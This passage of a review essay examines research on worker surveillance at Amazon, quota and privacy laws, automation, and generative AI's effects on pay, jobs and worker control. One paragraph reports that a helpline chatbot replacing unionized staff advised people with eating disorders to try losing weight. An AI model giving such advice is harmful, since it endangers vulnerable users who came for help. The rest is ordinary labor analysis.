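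A second internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated that workers who pull items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. With an hour of breaks, this is about 215 movements an hour. Four workers told the Senate HELP Committee that Amazon expected 350 to 450 picks an hour. If each pick counts as one movement, workers at that pace would pass the limit well before the end of a shift.

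Amazon says Elderwand tested forced breaks and found that they did not reduce injuries. This explains why Amazon gave up on the breaks, but it is little help in judging whether the limit was right.

Amazon's broadest defense is that its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. It attributes the extra speed to storing products closer to customers and cutting out steps. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast people work inside the buildings, so the trend cannot show that their pace is harmless.

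Overall, the evidence supports Nguyen's claim that the warehouses are dangerous, and it makes pace a likely cause. Nobody has shown how much of the excess injuries comes from monitoring and how much comes from repetitive lifting that would hurt workers even without scanners.

### The employers' case

Employers give safety, theft and efficiency as reasons for monitoring, and some of their examples are persuasive. Amazon uses algorithms to direct workers toward shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which it claims reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5%. Cameras in its vans warn drivers about unsafe driving. If it continues, the driver's employer finds out, so the cameras are also a way to supervise drivers.

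Warehouses have valuable goods to protect, and Rina goes through several anti-theft screenings when she leaves. Any business also needs some idea of how much work gets done. Both needs justify collecting some data, but preventing theft does not require counting bathroom trips.

Vallas, Johnston and Mommadova (2022) found in *Prime Suspect* that many of Amazon's warehouse workers accept the system as a whole. *The Constant Boss* gives little sense of this, perhaps because Nguyen spoke with unions and workers' rights groups, which mostly hear from people with complaints. Acceptance is relevant to how oppressive the work feels, but a worker can still hurt her back meeting a target she thinks is fair.

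### Remedies and their results

Nguyen considers three kinds of remedy: limiting the harms, giving workers rights over their data, and restricting monitoring itself. Mateescu develops these in *Challenging Worker Datafication* and adds steps workers can take themselves.

Laws on warehouse quotas are the most direct response to Rina's situation. New York and California ban firing warehouse workers for missing quotas that interfere with bathroom and rest breaks. By December 2024, four states required warehouse employers to disclose their quotas and the penalties for missing them. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over quotas in June 2024. Amazon said it had no "fixed quotas", which may be literally true of a target that changes with the team's performance. A quota law that does not cover such targets would not apply to the practice Nguyen describes.

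Federal safety law has been a weak deterrent. OSHA can fine an employer little more than $16,000 for a serious violation. Its proposed penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years came to less than $300,000.

Some places have passed Fair Workweek laws to address unstable schedules. These laws ban on-call shifts and require advance notice of working hours, which moves part of the cost of a slow day back to the employer.

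Data rights are less direct. California's privacy law allows employees of large businesses to see, correct and delete their data and to stop its sale. A worker in Rina's position could use it to request her time-off-task record, but she would still have to keep up with the required pace. Mateescu also points out that people rarely get time at work to study their employer's data policies. In Illinois, workers have won lawsuits over biometric data, including one against a logistics company that scanned fingerprints without proper notice and consent. An employer can avoid losing such a lawsuit by handing out a consent form, much like the one the van drivers had to sign.

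New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias, publish the results and notify applicants. Researchers from Data & Society and partner institutions tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024). Student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their tools fall outside it. This makes the law very hard to enforce, since an outsider cannot tell an exempt company from one ignoring the rules.

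In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, and also blamed unclear definitions. The audits cover only hiring, so even full compliance would not change how fast current employees must work or how they are disciplined.

Some researchers want to ban certain kinds of data collection. The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues that making data fairer or more accurate does not help when the purpose is exploitative, such as working out the lowest pay each worker will tolerate. In other cases the measurement is worthless. German journalists tested software that judged job applicants' personalities from video interviews, and found that putting on glasses or a headscarf changed the result.

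Bans are harder to design for data with legitimate uses. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, one of the federal bills that the Senate staff recommended, would limit collection to what is reasonably related to the employer's operations. Amazon could plausibly argue that scanning speed meets that test.

Union contracts can be more specific. The Teamsters, who represent drivers at UPS, won a rule that the company cannot discipline a worker based on data alone. UNITE HERE, the hotel workers' union, has negotiated over tracking and privacy. Someone in the workplace can check whether the employer follows these terms, but the many workers without a union get no help from them. Employers can also use privacy as an argument against organizing. Amazon put up posters warning that the Amazon Labor Union was collecting workers' personal information, with the slogan "protect your signature & your privacy".

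Workers have also gathered their own data. When the delivery company Shipt replaced its pay formula with a more opaque one, workers pooled screenshots of their pay so that researchers at MIT could work out how their pay had changed. The app Para showed DoorDash couriers tips that the platform hid from them. In 2021, while couriers were striking over pay, DoorDash changed its code and cut Para off.

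## Automation and generative AI as a change in who does the work and what it is worth

In *AI in Context*, Mateescu and Elish (2019) found that automation mostly rearranged workers' work, though companies often sell it as a way to do without them. They conducted 15 interviews and about ten hours of observation in the winter and spring of 2018, mainly with visitors to a farm machinery show in Kentucky and with unionized staff and managers at supermarkets in Los Angeles.

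The project began when one of the two researchers put some bananas on a self-checkout scanner and the right price appeared. She complimented the attendant on a machine that could recognize fruit. The attendant explained that she had entered the code herself from her station. Mateescu and Elish call such workers "human infrastructure", meaning the people a system needs to work properly.

Self-checkout gave cashiers a different and sometimes harder job. Lisa, who had worked in grocery stores for 24 years, said overseeing six machines was about as much as she could manage. Confused shoppers tended to freeze instead of asking for help, so she had to read their body language. A sales manager wanted the most experienced cashiers in this role, because an inattentive one would let people leave with unscanned goods. Luis, another cashier, unjammed the cash dispensers, which was not in his job description.

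Stores also had targets for the share of shoppers using the machines, such as 30% at one location. One cashier believed that managers deliberately let the ordinary lines grow until frustrated customers scanned their own groceries. A store manager said the machines freed cashiers to help elsewhere.

On farms, much of the extra work comes before any benefit. Farmers may have to rearrange fields or barns so that sensors get good readings, then calibrate the equipment and interpret the data. They can test a new tool only about once a year, and the weather changes between tests, so farmers struggle to tell whether the tool or the weather improved the harvest. A large operation can make a lot of money from a 0.25% increase in yield, while a small farm may never recover the cost.

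Mateescu and Elish conclude that workers usually get neither recognition nor pay for the new skills. Their interviews are good evidence of the extra duties but too few to establish the effect on wages. They also note that the number of cashiers in the United States had grown despite self-checkout. But stores might have hired even more cashiers without the machines.

### Four ways generative AI changes work

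*Generative AI and Labor*, a primer by Nguyen and Mateescu published in December 2024, extends this argument to generative AI, meaning models that learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to produce text, images, audio or code. The primer draws on journalism and other people's research, and its cases illustrate four processes.

Companies turn what workers produce into training data. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to its authors' publications, and academics complained that they had not been asked or told. Employees generally have little say over the content they produce. A person's appearance can become data too. Body scans and image generators make it easier for fashion brands to reuse a fashion model's image without paying again. A report by Data & Society and Cornell University's Worker Institute also warns that AI threatens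 fair pay for models. Brands can generate "diverse" faces, which may leave less work for models of color.

Hidden workers keep AI systems running. Data workers label examples and rate a model's answers during its development. Workers in Kenya for the outsourcing firm Sama had to review and label material for OpenAI that included hate speech and sexual abuse. Other workers do part of the work of a product already on the market. The writer Laura Preston was one of the human operators behind Brenda, a real estate chatbot, and adjusted its messages during its conversations with customers.

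Amazon's cashierless checkout is a more disputed example. When the first store opened in 2018, press coverage predicted the end of frontline retail jobs. Nguyen and Mateescu write that nearly 1,000 workers in India reviewed most of the transactions. Amazon disputes this and says the workers mainly labeled video to improve the system.

Clients can also relabel a job as editing and pay less for it. Some copywriters now "re-humanize" AI-generated text for less than they used to earn for similar work, on the grounds that they contribute less. But a poor draft can take as long to repair as a good one takes to write. Work is devalued in this sense when the rate falls because software is said to do part of the job, whether or not the person's effort falls too. A journalist in an Associated Press survey compared generative AI to self-checkout, because staff now did editing and proofreading that would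 once have gone to freelancers.

Generative AI tools that assist workers can also supervise them. Some call centers use generative AI to guide agents during calls, including how they respond emotionally. Cogito sells software that coaches agents and quantifies their conversations. Employers can also use agents' past answers to generate scripts for future calls, so agents contribute to the rules that restrict them. These uses extend algorithmic management, which the institute described in 2019, to the wording of conversations.

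### Two readings of a call-center study

The best evidence on such assistants comes from a study the primer cites, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which analyzed data on 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents got the AI assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

The assistant increased the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found evidence that agents learned from the tool and that their English improved. In the 2023 working paper, they reported that customers responded more positively and that the company kept more of its agents.

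Nguyen and Mateescu focus more on where the assistant's advice came from. They discuss tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but cannot easily put into words, such as how to build rapport with an angry customer. A model can find phrases that build rapport in transcripts of past calls and suggest them to another worker. In their view, the software reproduces knowledge that workers gained through experience.

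Brynjolfsson and his fellow economists describe a similar mechanism. The abstract of their working paper offers "suggestive evidence" that the model spreads the best practices of more able workers. The disagreement is about who should benefit. A novice learns the job sooner, which is valuable, and experienced workers have always passed on techniques to new ones. But the best agents gain little from a tool that may have learned from them, and an employer who can give every novice the best agents' phrases has less reason to pay extra for experience. The productivity results measure issues resolved per hour, so they cannot show whether extra pay for experience fell.

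In a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, customer-service agents with an AI assistant responded faster and took a larger part in the conversation, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). They continued to do so later in the chat, when the assistant was no longer active, which suggests they weren't only pasting in its suggestions. This complicates the idea that assistants make workers passive. The assistant helped agents diagnose problems and propose solutions, though, so the experiment is little help in judging software that scores them.

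### What AI can do and what has happened to jobs

The 2024 primer's claims about the technology are outdated. Nguyen and Mateescu wrote that generative AI "merely responds to prompts by summarizing content" from its input data. They said it was still useful to consumers only for things like drafting emails, tutoring and general queries.

The Remote Labor Index is a demanding test of that view. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so skepticism still looked reasonable. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and that two other leading models scored about 21%. An agent that completes two in five of these projects to a professional standard is doing much more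 than summarizing.

The primer also said that forecasts of mass unemployment had "failed to materialize". That claim has held up better, although young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

*(404) Job Not Found* (Akanegbu, 2026), Data & Society's report on AI training in Atlanta, also cites the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group that named AI as one of four factors making it harder for graduates to find professional work. The report adds Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that the unemployment rate for college graduates had risen by 30% since September 2022, compared with about 18% for all workers. The unemployment figures are weak evidence about AI, because the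 period starts before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and a difference between two groups does not identify its cause.

Other research finds little effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Wall Street research showed the existing order absorbing AI, with the rewards so far going mostly to people already doing well. That fits the institute's concern with inequality better than it fits predictions of mass unemployment.

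These findings are compatible. A company can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, and young workers in a few occupations are too small a group to change total employment much. But the Danish data end in 2024, before agents could finish many freelance projects, so they are a poor guide to what happens once employers use such agents.

### Training for jobs that may not exist

Policymakers and employers often respond to these worries by recommending training. Akanegbu, a cultural anthropologist, studied what that advice means for Black workers in Atlanta. Between February and August 2025 she visited ten sites, including training programs and technology conferences, and conducted 34 interviews with trainees, educators, employers, officials and others.

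Akanegbu found that institutions wanted workers to have "AI literacy" but rarely defined it. She calls this strategic abstraction, because the vagueness lets leaders announce ambitious goals and leaves individuals to work out how to meet them. Several workers did not know whether the term meant writing code, using a chatbot or putting the right keywords on a résumé. Microsoft's online skills assessment mainly defined expertise as the ability to use Microsoft's own AI tools and guide others in using them.

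Few of the programs focused on AI, apart from those employers ran for white-collar staff. Job-preparation classes taught AI mostly as a way to get past automated hiring systems. In one exercise, students used software to compare a résumé with a job description, then raised their match score.

None of the marketed training programs guaranteed employment. One 32-week cybersecurity course had a 97% pass rate on a difficult networking exam and paid the exam fees, but it offered no wages or formal route into a job. Derrick, a student on a local cybersecurity course, pointed out that a free class still costs a lot if it meets during working hours. Some people completed several programs, hoping the next one would lead to a job. Akanegbu reports that employers still preferred applicants with four-year degrees.

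Even a degree was not always enough to get a job. Taiwo, a Nigerian-born data scientist with a master's degree, grew so frustrated with online applications that he began going to Atlanta's airport every day. He sat at bars near the gates with his résumé and looked for travelers working on laptops. His difficulty had as much to do with immigration as with AI, since employers lost interest when they learned that he needed visa sponsorship.

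DataWorks, a program at Georgia Tech, hires novices for a year, with pay and health insurance, and trains them while they complete data projects for clients. Akanegbu found no other program that paid its participants. But DataWorks does not place people in their next job, and it may be hard to reproduce outside a university.

Akanegbu met most participants at events or through everyday encounters, and she did not compare trainees with similar people without training. Her report therefore explains why a certificate may not lead to work, but it cannot show whether trainees do better than they would have otherwise. She recommends that programs track who gets stable jobs and living wages by race, class and neighborhood, which would help answer that question.

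Akanegbu has developed the subject in two shorter publications. *From Plantations to Platforms* (Akanegbu, 2026) reviews earlier research on AI, race and labor. In a February policy brief, Oduro and Akanegbu (2026) recommend changes to federal, state and local AI literacy efforts. They describe workers who take a course to enter a field but find only short-term, low-wage work.

### Pay, control and who decides

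The institute's claims about pay and control do not depend on how well AI performs. A client can cut a copywriter's rate whether the AI-generated draft is poor or excellent. Better models may even make the problem worse, because workers have less bargaining power when software can replace them.

So far, though, the evidence for lower pay is mostly individual cases. The Danish study found no effect on earnings, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment in the United States changed more than pay. But both studies mainly cover employees, while the copywriters and illustrators in the 2024 primer are often freelancers, whose rates can fall without any employer cutting a salary. The results therefore do not refute the claim of lower pay.

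Disputes over who decides are better documented. Soon after helpline workers at the National Eating Disorders Association voted to form a union, the nonprofit dismissed them and used a chatbot instead. It had to suspend the chatbot after the bot advised people to try losing weight. A current model might well avoid that mistake, but the staff would still have had no say in the decision to replace them.

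Unions have given some workers more influence. In their 2023 contract negotiations, Hollywood writers sought control over how they used generative AI, with full credit and pay, rather than a ban. An arbitrator later ruled that managers at the news organization Politico had violated the AI terms of a union contract because their AI editorial tools did not meet journalistic standards.

Data & Society broadened this research in 2025. In May, it held an online workshop, "What Is Work Worth?", where 50 researchers, organizers, artists and others discussed 15 projects on generative AI and work. Later that year, the program conducted 15 interviews with 21 experts for its next primer, published in April 2026.

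In that primer, Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026), in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, argue that the AI industry's plans depend on workers having little power. They describe four trends:

- Weaponized efficiency: employers choose measures of productivity that justify AI and put more pressure on workers. Amazon, for example, uses artificial data to simulate warehouses and set performance benchmarks for real people.
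- Institutional capture: technology companies make themselves hard to replace in underfunded public services. New work-reporting rules for Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, require officials to process millions of verifications, and states are trying to use AI to cope.
- Occupational erosion: companies use AI to redefine expertise. The Washington Post planned to hire more "nonprofessional writers" with an AI editor to coach them, a few months before it laid off many professional staff.
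- Racial and structural inequality: AI adds to existing differences in status and security. Cuts to junior jobs in film and television, for instance, can undo recent gains in diversity because those jobs are where many underrepresented workers start.

The argument about efficiency is the most useful of these, because it explains how AI can speed up individual tasks without saving much work overall. For example, insurers use generative AI to deny claims faster, and hospitals use it to appeal the denials. The primer also discusses "workslop", a popular term for AI-generated material too poor to move a task forward. Nguyen and her co-authors link it to the pressure on workers to look productive. An employer who counts documents may record a gain even if other workers have to rewrite them.

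The primer is less convincing on what AI can do. It quotes a description of language models as "synthetic text extruding machines", which is hard to reconcile with the freelance results of late 2026. It also says that most corporations have struggled to find viable uses for recent AI tools, and that Amazon, Salesforce and Walmart used AI as an excuse for layoffs. AI may have been an excuse for some of the cuts, but checking which jobs the software took over becomes more important as the tools improve. The experts came from labor and civil society groups, policy and research, so the primer has little first-hand evidence of employers' reasons.

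It has better evidence for giving workers more say. Mateescu and colleagues cite Gallup polling in which people who reported high agency at work were more likely to adopt generative AI. These people may simply have better jobs, but the result gives some reason to doubt that worker control would block the technology. They also cite a Brookings Institution report that found a "stark mismatch" between the occupations most exposed to generative AI and those where workers have unions or similar support.

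In *Beyond the Hype*, Data & Society announced a cross-sector research project for 2026 to identify policy priorities and groups of workers who could organize together.
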